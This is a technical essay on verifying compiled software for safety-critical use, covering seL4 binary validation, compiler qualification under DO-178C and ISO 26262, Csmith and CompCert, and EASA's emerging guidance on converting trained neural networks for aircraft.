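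Suppose gcc had used an arithmetic shift, which copies the leftmost bit instead of filling the gap with a zero. Tests with everyday numbers would still pass, because the leftmost bit is zero for any sum below 2^31. The solver could find the counterexample i = 2,147,483,648 and j = 0, for which the correct result is 1,073,741,824 but the faulty binary would return 3,221,225,472.

A binary can match its source code and still compute the wrong result. If i is 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number, and j is 1, their sum wraps around to 0, so the function returns 0 as the average. The source and the binary both do this, so the match succeeds. Only the proof about the source code can show that such a result is acceptable or never occurs.

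The paper's next example contains a mismatch between the C code and the machine code printed beside it. The C code is supposed to average eight numbers but divides their sum by 2, while the machine code shifts the sum by three places, which divides it by 8. This is presumably a slip in preparing the example, and the solver would have rejected the pair.

### Branches, loops and the rules of C

For a function with branches, the tool records the condition for reaching each point in the graph and the value of each variable there. Where two branches meet again, the tool writes each variable's value as an if-then-else expression. The solver can then compare the final values of the two graphs as it did for `avg`.

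Loops are harder because a program can repeat them any number of times. If a loop runs exactly four times, the compiler may replace it with four copies of its body. The tool uses the solver to check whether the C program can reach the start of the loop a fifth time. If it can't, the tool can treat the C loop as four copies too.

For a loop without a small fixed limit, the tool looks for a point in the C loop and a point in the binary loop where the variables correspond. It then uses induction, proving that they correspond at the start and that, if they correspond on some passes, they still do on the next. The tool finds the right pair of points by trial and error, which took 84 attempts for the hardest of the 43 loops in the study.

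The binary proof also relies on the earlier seL4 proof, which established that the kernel's source code follows the rules of C. For example, a C program must not read memory through a null pointer, and the compiler may assume that it never does. Without the earlier result, the comparison would show only that the binary agrees with the source code for as long as the source code follows these rules.

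### Two optimisation levels

Sewell and colleagues ran the comparison on two builds of the kernel, with gcc's optimisation set to level 1 and level 2:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proofs completed | 234 | 145 |
| Proofs that failed | 0 | 18 |
| Comparisons abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

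At level 1, the 234 proofs cover every function in the original C proof. Of the 26 functions without a proof, 21 control the hardware directly, and the original proof also left them out. Three are start-up functions with nested loops, and two belong to an optional shortcut for speed. The comparison also leaves out about 600 lines of assembly code.

At gcc's optimization level 2, the decompiler could handle about 98% of the binary, but the tool completed proofs for only 64% of the function pairs. Most of the 18 failures came from loops that gcc had rearranged so heavily that the tool could not match points in the binary to points in the source. Many of the abandoned comparisons involved functions into which gcc had copied hardware operations. These gaps don't imply that gcc made a mistake. But the kernel was usually compiled at level 2, and using level 1 to get the fuller proof made its operations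 15 to 20% slower.

The researchers found no compiler faults, but the seL4 team had already worked around all the known ones by rearranging code, choosing particular versions of gcc and turning off some options. The researchers did find small differences between the rules the compiler used for C and those used in the proof. For example, gcc may assume that a program never uses one memory address for two incompatible types of data at once. The earlier proof had not specifically addressed this rule, and a search for compiler bugs alone would not have revealed the gap.

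### The costs and what the proof still trusts

The computing time was modest, even with another six to eight hours for decompilation. Preparing the code took more thought. The researchers changed some of the kernel's data types so that the compiler could arrange them in memory in only one way, and they rewrote parts of two functions that the tools could not handle. They had to adjust the decompiler whenever they switched gcc versions, because it relies on guesses about how the compiler uses the stack, where a program keeps temporary values. A wrong guess should make the decompiler fail rather than approve a wrong binary, since it has to prove each description it produces.

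The method translated decompiled functions into graphs automatically, but this translation was unproven, and the researchers also had to trust the SMT solvers. In *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, Sewell (2014) set out to repeat the result with the most dependable tools available. He had formalised the rules, but his worked example was still incomplete.

The proof about the seL4 binary also depends on the ARM model. If the model described the shift instruction incorrectly, the decompiler would still produce a valid proof, but it wouldn't apply to real ARM processors. The Cambridge project began in 2000 with a proof that one processor design, the ARM6, correctly implemented an early version of the instruction set. No such proof connects the later model to modern chips, so researchers tested it extensively against real hardware, and the seL4 proof rests partly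 on those tests.

In aviation, *Using Formal Proof to meet Executable Object Code and Coverage Objectives* (O'Halloran and Tudor, 2017) describes a proof of concept, developed with unmanned systems in mind, for automatically verifying executable object code under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

### Why equality is a workable goal

Engineers could check the Sizewell B and seL4 binaries against their source because they could give both the source and the binary an exact meaning. They required equal results, so nobody had to decide how large a difference would be safe. The compiler could still change almost everything about how a program computed those results, as gcc did when it replaced a division with a shift.

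The engineers still had to choose which results to compare. The 2013 seL4 proof covers the values that functions return and the contents of memory, but not how long the kernel takes to produce them. Sewell extended the approach to timing in his later doctoral thesis. In a system with deadlines, timing can matter as much as the answer.

Integer arithmetic also makes equality much easier to achieve. If a compiler reorders a sum of 32-bit integers, the result stays the same, even when the sum wraps around, and a solver can prove it. Reordering a floating-point sum can change the result, so an equality check could reject a compiled neural network even if all its weights were unchanged. Airbus Helicopters and ONERA therefore used an error margin.

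## Compiler qualification, CompCert and Csmith

Engineers who compare a binary with its source, as they did for Sizewell B and seL4, have to repeat the comparison whenever the program changes. If they could show that the compiler was reliable, the evidence would cover everything it compiled. Aviation's formal process for establishing such trust is tool qualification, which RTCA described in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. Aircraft developers don't usually qualify their compilers, and much of their reasoning also applies to the programs that quantize and compile neural networks.

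### When a team has to qualify a tool

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. In *AdaCore Technologies for Airborne Software*, Pothon and Ochem (2025) describe this as a trade in which work on the tool replaces systematic checks of its output. For example, a program that checks source code against a coding standard needs no qualification if an engineer also checks the same code by hand.

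DO-178C sorts tools by how an error in the tool could affect the software:

- **Criterion 1:** the output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could only miss an error, but the team also uses its result to justify skipping other work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could only miss an error, and the team relies on it for nothing beyond the task it performs.

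A static analyser that proves a program never divides by zero could fall under criterion 2 or criterion 3. Criterion 3 applies if the analyser only replaces a review of the source code for such errors, but criterion 2 applies if the team also drops some robustness tests because of the proof. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that this second use calls for more rigour because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification to catch errors, and the team is removing one of them.

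The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), as the FAA circular shows:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest level. It has 76 objectives, compared with 14 for TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). Most tools are TQL-5, which requires no evidence about the tool's development. At TQL-4, the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, and someone must verify that the tool meets them.

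The tool's developer can't complete qualification alone, because the team using the tool has to write down what it needs the tool to do, install it in its own working environment and test it there. A tool is qualified only for a particular project and purpose, so Pothon and Ochem call a vendor's product "qualifiable" at most. The team can limit qualification to the functions it relies on. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) gives the example of the Rust compiler, which may soon measure MC/DC as well as compile. A team that used it for MC/DC would not have to qualify the whole compiler, although even the first step of the measurement involves large parts of it.

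### Why aircraft compilers usually go unqualified

A compiler's output becomes part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 applies, and qualifying the compiler for a Level A project would require TQL-1. But the Forum for Aeronautical Software lists the source-code compiler among the tools that typically need no qualification, because the team verifies its output by testing the application. Qualifying the compiler would be expensive and save comparatively little, since DO-178C requires those tests anyway.

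Qualification can be worthwhile for code generators, which turn diagrams into source code. In one DO-330 scenario, a team can meet the objectives for low-level tests by qualifying the generator and doing some further verification.

Relying on tests is harder to defend when a team wants to replace them with proofs. DO-333 allows formal analysis to satisfy every objective for the executable object code except compatibility with the target computer. If the team proves properties of the source code, it must also show that the compiler preserved those properties. Pothon and Ochem suggest compiling two versions of the program, one with run-time checks of the proved conditions, and running the integration tests on both. Matching results give some confidence in the compiler, but only for the tested inputs.

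The FAA circular calls for a change impact analysis when a previously qualified tool or its environment changes. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program verifier still under development, describes an acute tension between adding features quickly and the discipline required by DO-330, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may have to be requalified. Deep-learning compilers also change quickly.

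### Cars, industry and railways

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, grades tools on two measures, tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD). A tool is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor hide one, and TI2 otherwise. It is TD1 if the developer has high confidence of preventing or catching the resulting error, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* gives the resulting tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1, which needs no qualification. A TI2 tool's TCL has the same number as its TD. A higher number means a stricter requirement, the reverse of the numbering in aviation.

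Suppose a supplier compiles the software for a car's brakes. The compiler could produce a faulty executable, so its impact is TI2. If the supplier reviews the source code carefully but hardly tests the compiled program, it can have little confidence that it would notice a compiler fault, so detection is rated TD3. The compiler is therefore TCL3 and needs qualification. Arm says that compiler toolchains generally fall into this class.

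The same compiler can be classified as TCL1 if the supplier's other checks are good enough. *Rule A1-2-1*, from a set of C++ coding rules for cars, suggests measures that could improve error detection, such as achieving MC/DC coverage on the generated assembly code or implementing the safety requirements in different ways on two microcontrollers. But the supplier shouldn't rely on coverage alone, because both branches of the faulty bounds check described earlier would count as covered even though the compiler had put an 8 where the 7 should be.

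IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, classifies tools by what they do. T1 tools, such as text editors, generate nothing that ends up in the executable. T2 tools check the software and could miss a fault. T3 tools contribute to the executable, so a compiler is T3 however thoroughly the team tests its output. The railway standard EN 50128 uses the same classes. *AdaCore qualifies C compiler for Alstom's safety-critical railway systems*, a press release in Silicon UK, reports a T3 qualification that included correcting several issues identified as critical.

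### Random programs against real compilers

Testing a compiler is difficult because the tester has to know what each compiled program ought to do. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) avoided this problem by comparing compilers with each other. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that do some calculations and then print a checksum of their global variables. The researchers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If two versions print 7041 and another prints 12, the compiler that produced the third version is probably wrong.

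The comparison makes sense only if the program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading through a null pointer, for which a compiler may do anything. In another 52 cases, the compiler may choose between options, such as the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding programs whose output depends on any of these behaviours.

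Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Several were routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems. One version of GCC that shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function comparing 1 with 255, so that it evaluated 1 > 255 as true.

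Developers of critical software have often turned optimization off to avoid such faults. This helps, but 23 of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimization disabled, and 11 of those produced wrong code.

A newer release of a compiler can produce wrong code more often than an older one. Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with successive compiler releases. LLVM's rate of wrong code was about 0.17% in version 2.2, 7.5% in version 2.4 and 0.0002% in version 2.8. The last figure probably makes LLVM look more reliable than it was, because its developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found.

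Adding Csmith's random programs to the compilers' own test suites did not significantly raise coverage of the compilers' source code, but the programs exposed bugs that the suites had missed.

Later generators have continued to find compiler bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr reported in 2020 that their generator, YARPGen, had found more than 220 in GCC, LLVM and Intel's C++ compiler. Verification tools have bugs too. Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011) describes using Csmith to debug a static analyser, which in turn exposed a few bugs in Csmith.

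The 2011 version of Csmith generated no floating-point numbers, which made exact comparison much simpler. People who test deep-learning compilers have to decide how large a difference counts as a bug.

### What Csmith found in CompCert

CompCert has a mathematical proof that it translates C correctly. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time testing it with Csmith. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

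Earlier versions did have faults. Six were in front-end code that the proof did not cover. One affected this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The function should always return 1, because the expression in brackets is either 0 or 1 and −1 is smaller than both. The code CompCert generated returned 0, presumably because CompCert had treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Partly in response to these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover such conversions.

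Two more bugs involved the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The proof didn't rule this out because the description left out the limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the bugs did not lead to a wrong program.

The researchers found no optimizer bugs in CompCert, though they had found them in every other compiler they tested. This doesn't prove that CompCert's optimizer has none, but Csmith had exposed wrong code from each commercial compiler within a few hours of testing.

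### What the proof says

Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018), in *CompCert*, state the theorem for a source program S and a compiled program C. If CompCert produces C without reporting an error, then everything C can do is something S was allowed to do, except that C may behave better where S contains an error. Write B(S) and B(C) for the sets of observable behaviours of the two programs. Then:

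If CompCert successfully compiles a source program, every observable behavior of the compiled code either matches a behavior of the source program or improves on one.

The compiled program may have only some of the behaviors the source allows. Suppose a program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints F and the other G. C allows the functions to be called in either order, so B(S) contains both FG and GF. The theorem still holds if the compiled program always prints FG.

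The words "improves on" cover errors such as writing to the third element of a two-element array. The compiled program might overwrite the address that tells the processor where to continue, with unpredictable results. Or the optimizer might remove the write because nothing reads the array afterwards, so that the program ends normally. The theorem allows both outcomes, so its guarantee is useful in practice only for source code without such errors, and engineers need other evidence that the code has none.

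By 2018 CompCert had grown to 20 passes and 11 intermediate languages. Each pass in the front end and back end has its own proof, and the developers combine these proofs to cover the whole translation from C to assembly. The full proof is about 100,000 lines long and took six person-years. The Coq proof assistant checks every step.

The proof does not cover preprocessing, some elements of parsing, the assembler or the linker. It also does not cover execution time, because Leroy's definition of a program's behaviour does not include it.

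### CompCert in a nuclear power station

The German company MTU makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. A digital controller starts each engine and maintains its speed. MTU had compiled the controller's software with a conventional compiler. Engineers had to evaluate each new compiler bug that was found and sometimes change the code. Once the supplier stopped supporting the version in use, MTU could either pay the supplier to check whether new bugs affected that version or qualify a newer one.

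The engineers qualified CompCert instead, under the nuclear software standard IEC 60880. MTU's general strategy requires a structured development process for the tool, good experience in use and validation that it works reliably. The engineers divided the compilation into stages and used different evidence for each:

| Stage | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | gcc | A test suite and strict coding rules |
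| Translation from C to assembly | CompCert | The correctness proof |
| Assembling and linking | gcc | Translation validation with a tool called Valex |

Valex compares the finished executable with CompCert's internal record of the assembly code. It checks that the functions are present, that their instructions match, and that the variables have the right size, starting value and location. The static analyser Astrée shows that the source code is free of errors that would void CompCert's guarantee. The engineers also qualified Valex and Astrée.

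CompCert reduced the estimated worst-case processor load by about 28% and the stack memory by around 40%. The comparison favours CompCert because MTU had run the old compiler without optimization to limit the risk of faults. The engineers trusted CompCert's proof enough to switch optimization on. The paper's authors include employees of MTU and of AbsInt, which sells CompCert, so the results come from the customer and the vendor.

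The controller's software suited the method well because it uses a restricted subset of C and mostly integer arithmetic. It needed only one change to the source code.

Airbus engineers have also evaluated CompCert for Level A flight-control software, as Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues describe in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*. CompCert lacked loop optimizations in 2018. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) describes one, added to a research version, that moves calculations out of a loop when their result is the same on every pass. Its developers built it from several simple steps, each with its own fairly short proof.

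### A sabotaged compiler

Qualification is mainly a defence against honest mistakes. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a sabotaged compiler. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a backdoor. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, it adds the sabotage to the new compiler. The attacker can then remove the sabotage from the source code, and reviewers won't find it there because it survives only in the binary.

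David Wheeler's 2009 doctoral thesis proposed a defence, diverse double-compiling. Suppose an engineer has a suspect compiler binary and the source code from which it supposedly built itself:

1. The engineer compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler consists of different instructions from the suspect binary, but it should translate programs in the same way.
2. The engineer uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
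3. The engineer compares the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

If the suspect binary has not been sabotaged and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the two files are identical. Any difference needs an explanation, which may be sabotage or just an embedded date. The method fails if the unrelated compiler contains the same sabotage. Wheeler demonstrated the method on GCC and other compilers.

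Test suites, random programs and years of good service provide evidence against accidental faults but little evidence against sabotage, because a malicious compiler can compile every program correctly except its target. DO-330 also requires configuration management, so that developers use the version they qualified. This makes it harder to swap in another compiler, but it doesn't help if the qualified version was already sabotaged.

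CompCert's proof is similarly limited because it covers the translation as its developers wrote it in Coq, but another compiler produces the CompCert program that engineers run. Comparing a binary with its source, as at Sizewell B, can reveal both accidental errors and sabotage, unless the attacker also controls the comparison tools. Wheeler's method does not detect a bug or backdoor that is visible in the compiler's source code.

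A similar rebuild could expose a quantizer that tampers with weights, but only if builds without tampering match each other. Liu and Tsai's builds did not always match.

### What a qualified quantizer would have to show

A quantizer produces the weights that are used in service, so criterion 1 would apply to it, as it does to a compiler. At Level A, the quantizer would need TQL-1 unless someone verified its output independently.

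Its requirements would have to specify the number formats and network operations it supports, how it uses calibration data and what it does with input it can't handle. They would also have to specify how close the output must be to the original, which is easy for simple rounding. If the multiples are 0.2 apart, no weight may move by more than 0.1, so 0.47 may become 0.4 but not 0.2. A quantizer could meet this requirement for every weight and still change the network's decisions, as Rane's 8-bit classifiers did. Qualification would establish only that the tool meets its requirements, so the aircraft developer would need a separate argument that a network with such rounding errors is still safe.

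CompCert's theorem suggests a possible form of guarantee for a deep-learning compiler. The definition of the source network could allow additions in any order, just as C allows either order for the two functions that print F and G. The compiler's proof would then show that the compiled network always gives one of the permitted results. This would rule out a wrong multiplication or a missing layer, but the permitted results might still include different decisions for the same image. Tests of the checkpoint ran it in only one order, so they would not cover the others. The guarantee would need to limit how far apart the permitted results can be.

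The compiler's developers would also have to account for code they didn't write. At TQL-1, tests must exercise the external components that a tool itself uses, such as routines for memory and files. If the compiler links ready-made routines for multiplying matrices into the finished program, those routines run on the aircraft and must be verified as airborne software.

DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. For a quantizer, a program that compares each stored weight with its original might provide much of the needed verification, and it would be far simpler than the quantizer. Because this program could miss an error but not insert one, it should need only TQL-4 or TQL-5. Checking compiled GPU code would be much harder.

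As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any vendor offers a qualifiable quantizer or deep-learning compiler. DO-330 applies to software tools in general, so it could cover one, but it leaves the requirements to the tool's developers and users. An aircraft developer who bought such a tool would therefore still have to decide how much the converted network may differ from the original.

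## Aviation's emerging rules for implementing a trained model

Aviation regulators want evidence about both the trained neural network and the program that runs it on the aircraft. The fullest guidance on how to provide this evidence is the second issue of the *Concept Paper*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. The guidance is not law, but developers can use it to prepare for approval while EASA writes binding rules, and EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

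### From one V to two

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with the left arm going down from requirements to finished code and the right arm going back up through increasingly complete tests. In a joint 2020 study, EASA and Daedalean, a company that worked with the agency on camera-based landing guidance, added a second V for machine learning. Their *CoDANN II* (2021) includes the resulting W-shaped diagram.

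In the first V, a team writes requirements for the model, collects data, trains the network and then tests it on data kept out of training. This V ends with a written description of the trained model (objective LM-15 in the concept paper).

The second V begins with that description. The team converts the model, adapts it to the aircraft's processor and builds the software or hardware that runs it. The result is the deployed artifact, which EASA calls the inference model. The team then tests the inference model, connects it to the sensors and the rest of the system, and verifies the whole system against its requirements.

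The intermediate description serves much the same purpose as the detailed requirements in a conventional project. Nobody can trace a weight of 0.43 to a requirement, but an engineer can check that the program multiplies by 0.43 where the description specifies it. The team has to validate the description before implementing it (IMP-02), because an error in the description would pass into the program unnoticed.

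Trust in a trained model, like trust in compiled code, comes mostly from testing it. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a team must qualify its training software only if it claims certification credit for that software, and EASA prefers teams to rely on the software as little as possible.

### What a conversion may change

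Under objective IMP-04, the team identifies every transformation made to the model after training, and the software tools and hardware that perform it. The team also checks how each one affects the model's behaviour and performance.

Some transformations, such as freezing a model, should not change what it computes. Freezing turns the model's weights into constants and removes the parts needed only for training. Other transformations save time or memory by changing the arithmetic. EASA lists two that a team may make during implementation: choosing a number format such as fixed point, and using Winograd algorithms for convolution.

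A convolution slides a small filter along its input. With three weights g0, g1 and g2 and four inputs d0 to d3, the first two outputs are:

y0 = d0·g0 + d1·g1 + d2·g2

y1 = d1·g0 + d2·g1 + d3·g2

This takes six multiplications. A Winograd algorithm needs only four:

m1 = (d0 − d2)·g0

m2 = (d1 + d2)·(g0 + g1 + g2)/2

m3 = (d2 − d1)·(g0 − g1 + g2)/2

m4 = (d1 − d3)·g2

The outputs are then y0 = m1 + m2 + m3 and y1 = m2 − m3 − m4. (The weights no longer change, so the program can calculate the sums of weights in advance.)

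The direct method and the Winograd algorithm agree in exact arithmetic, but they can differ in 32-bit floating point. Suppose the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the first three inputs are 1, 0 and −2^24. The direct method gives y0 = 1. The Winograd algorithm first computes 1 + 2^24, which rounds to 2^24. The next two products are both −2^23, so it gives y0 = 0. Real networks rarely combine numbers of such different sizes, and the usual discrepancy is far smaller. Still, a requirement that the outputs be identical would exclude the algorithm.

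EASA therefore has the team set tolerances for comparing the inference model's outputs with the trained model's (IMP-01). An optimization that stays within them can remain in the second V. If an optimization changes the model's behaviour or performance, the team has to take it back to the first V and verify the changed model there.

Whether a model passes depends on what the tolerance measures. Rane's 8-bit version of ResNet 50 would pass if the team allowed accuracy to fall by half a point, but fail if it allowed no more than one changed decision in 100. IMP-01 refers to the models' outputs, which suggests comparing them input by input, but it gives no figure, so the team has to justify its own, as Airbus Helicopters and ONERA did with their error margin.

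### Testing both models

Most of the tests appear twice in the concept paper, once for each model:

| What the team checks | Trained model | Inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the test data | LM-09 | IMP-08 |
| Behaviour against the requirements | LM-10 | IMP-11 |
| Stability when the input varies slightly, for example through sensor noise | LM-12 | IMP-09 |
| Robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog | LM-13 | IMP-10 |
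| Completeness of the verification | LM-16 | IMP-12 |

The team also feeds the performance results back into the safety assessment, which sets the metrics under objective SA-01. Suppose the assessment relies on a runway detector missing no more than 10 runways in 10,000 images. If the trained model misses 8 and the inference model misses 12, the assessment no longer holds, even though the conversion changed very little. The team also has to explain why the two results differ.

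EASA expects the team to test the inference model against requirements on the target platform, and then again within its subsystem, connected to the sensors that feed it. This is close to DO-178C's requirement to test the executable object code on the target computer.

Repeating tests on the converted model doesn't re-establish everything the team showed about the trained model. In the first V, the team also checks a generalization bound, a statistical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on the data it has seen (LM-14). The second V has no matching objective, so the bound applies to the model on the aircraft only if the conversion preserved it. The concept paper also suggests adversarial tests, which look for inputs that make the model fail, only for the trained model, though rounding the weights can create new weaknesses.

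Objective IMP-06 is meant to close such gaps by having the team list the properties that the conversion should preserve and verify that it has not adversely altered them. The concept paper mentions several ways to do this, including analysing the implementation or checking that both models give the same results on the same test data. It also says that special methods such as formal proof are expected to be necessary. That seems right for a property that covers all inputs, because two models that match on 10,000 images could still differ on another image.

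Under another objective, IMP-07, the team assesses how differences between the training and verification platforms, such as different mathematical libraries, could affect the model. The team can skip this assessment if it verifies all of the model's properties on the target platform with the inference model itself.

The software that runs the model must still meet the ordinary rules, for aircraft DO-178C or an equivalent (IMP-05). EASA considers its existing hardware guidance sufficient for some kinds of chip but not for GPUs, because their internal processes can interfere with each other in very complex ways and their timing may vary. A developer who plans to run a runway detector on a GPU, as Durand and colleagues do, therefore lacks sufficient hardware guidance even if every output of the converted model is correct.

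### New processors and bought-in models

Separating the two models makes it easier to decide what to repeat after a change. EASA works through several cases:

| Change | Evidence about training and the trained model | Evidence about the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model runs on a new processor | Mostly carries over | Team revisits all of it |
| The team adopts a newer training framework | Team revisits it | Team revisits all of it |
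| The model serves a new airport | Team revisits most of it | Team revisits nearly all of it |

Moving a trained model to a new processor does not change its weights or training data, so the earlier evidence about them remains valid. The team still has to repeat the conversion checks and the tests of the inference model. DO-178C treats unchanged source code on a new processor in a similar way.

A developer may also buy a ready-made model. If it still needs converting, all the implementation objectives apply. Some vendors instead supply a compiled library that they have already verified on a target platform. The buyer can then skip the objectives for carrying out the conversion and several of those for testing the trained model, but must still meet IMP-06 to IMP-11. The tests of the inference model are fairly straightforward. IMP-06 seems harder to meet without access to the original model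 or good records from the vendor, because it requires checking whether the conversion preserved the model's properties.

### Two drafts from EASA

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, and the consultation closed on 12 August. As EASA (2026) announced, the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present. Neither the announcement nor the summary that EASA (2026) presented to a conference of aviation authorities in September mentions changes to the implementation objectives. This is only weak evidence that the objectives will stay as they are, since both texts describe the draft's scope rather than its details.

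The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, containing what it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

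EASA said in the second issue of its concept paper that the paper would serve as a basis for formal rulemaking, so the final rules will probably keep the distinction between the trained model and the inference model. But the tolerances, the list of permitted optimizations and the exception for testing on the target could all change, and developers don't yet have a final European rule on them.

### An industry standard that stops at Level C

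Regulators usually recognize standards written jointly with industry, as they did with DO-178C. The counterpart for machine learning will have two names, ARP6983 at the American engineering society SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A joint committee has existed since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the publication target. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

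The delay is not very surprising, given that the first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments by the time of the presentation. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026. A collection of use cases showing developers how to apply the standard is not due until June 2027.

The first edition covers only models trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and the training must finish before the model enters service. Developers can't use it for software above Level C. It also leaves out information security, so it doesn't address a sabotaged converter or a weights file that somebody has replaced. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on security.

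The draft follows the same W shape as the concept paper. The existing software and hardware standards stay as they are, and the new standard adds a layer above them for the model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this layer has to address whether the implemented model matches the trained one, because engineers can't verify this by checking each software or hardware component separately. For example, a network might run partly on a processor and partly on a specialized chip, and each part could meet its own requirements while the combined rounding errors push the output outside the tolerance.

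Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's emphasis on the development process rather than on the deployed artifact. The agency wants developers to set requirements for six characteristics, including the model's expected error, the level of confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This position is closer to the older practice of testing object code, since even good training records reveal little about what a converter did to the model afterwards.

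### What the ceiling does to the object-code rules

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote a statement that EASA, too, will at first accept only machine learning that does not involve Level A or B components. Under this limit, one of DO-178C's two requirements for compiled code does not apply to neural networks. Developers have to find and verify instructions that cannot be traced to the source only in Level A software, so a deep-learning compiler can merge layers and insert calls to ready-made library routines in a Level C or D network without anyone having to account for each addition.

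The other requirement remains, since all five of DO-178C's objectives for testing the executable object code apply at Level C and three apply at Level D.

This is probably a sensible division of effort for now. If a converter drops a layer or reads the weights in the wrong order, almost any test on the target will show it. Tracing every instruction of an optimized matrix multiplication would take a lot of work and find few faults of that kind. Tests are more likely to miss a fault that appears only for rare values, like the faulty bounds check described earlier, and structural coverage won't help much either.

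If regulators later allow neural networks at Level A, they will have to decide what counts as a network's source code. An engineer could compare the machine code with the graph of operations, but the deep-learning compiler rewrites that graph before producing code. It may merge two layers into one, and DO-178C's definition of traceability was not written to determine whether the merged layer is traceable to the original two.

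### A small network that recommends altitudes

The FAA has already agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on how the company can show that a neural network complies with the rules. The compact network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose this function as a low-risk trial. The software is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

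Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the process. Collins first sent the FAA a white paper that covered the network's design, its intended operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results for the trained model. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, a document for settling questions that existing rules don't cover. The agreement applies to several FAA standards for aircraft equipment.

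Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the network's assurance requirements were not reduced because it was only one component of the software, but they do not describe how Collins verified the implementation. If Collins followed DO-178C at Level D, it had to test the executable object code against the high-level requirements and on the target computer, whatever it had already established about the trained model.

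The function is unusually easy to test in this way. The older algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any combination of inputs, so nobody has to label examples. A tester could run the network and the algorithm on thousands of simulated flights and look for cases such as a slight change in the aircraft's weight moving the network's recommendation by 4,000 feet. A compact network also has less need for a GPU or heavy quantization. The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing process, but a camera system has no older algorithm to check it against and usually needs a much larger network.

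### A sign reader tested as a model

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a harder case in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their research system finds and reads airport signs in camera images and is intended to meet Level C. They met four of the five DO-178C objectives for testing executable object code by testing the model rather than the compiled program. Presumably, they would meet only the fifth, compatibility with the target computer, on the real hardware.

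Tests on a model are quicker than tests on the compiled program and can cover many more images. A careful conversion may also leave every answer unchanged, as with Rane's strict 32-bit classifiers. If the sign reader's conversion is equally faithful, testing the compiled program would give the same results as testing the model.

But that is an assumption about the conversion, and the four objectives concern the executable object code because developers can't take such assumptions for granted. Even teams that have proved properties of their source code have to show that the compiler preserved them. It would be odd to ask less of a team that has only tested its model, since tests cover far fewer cases than a proof. EASA's IMP-06 calls for the same kind of evidence about a converted network.

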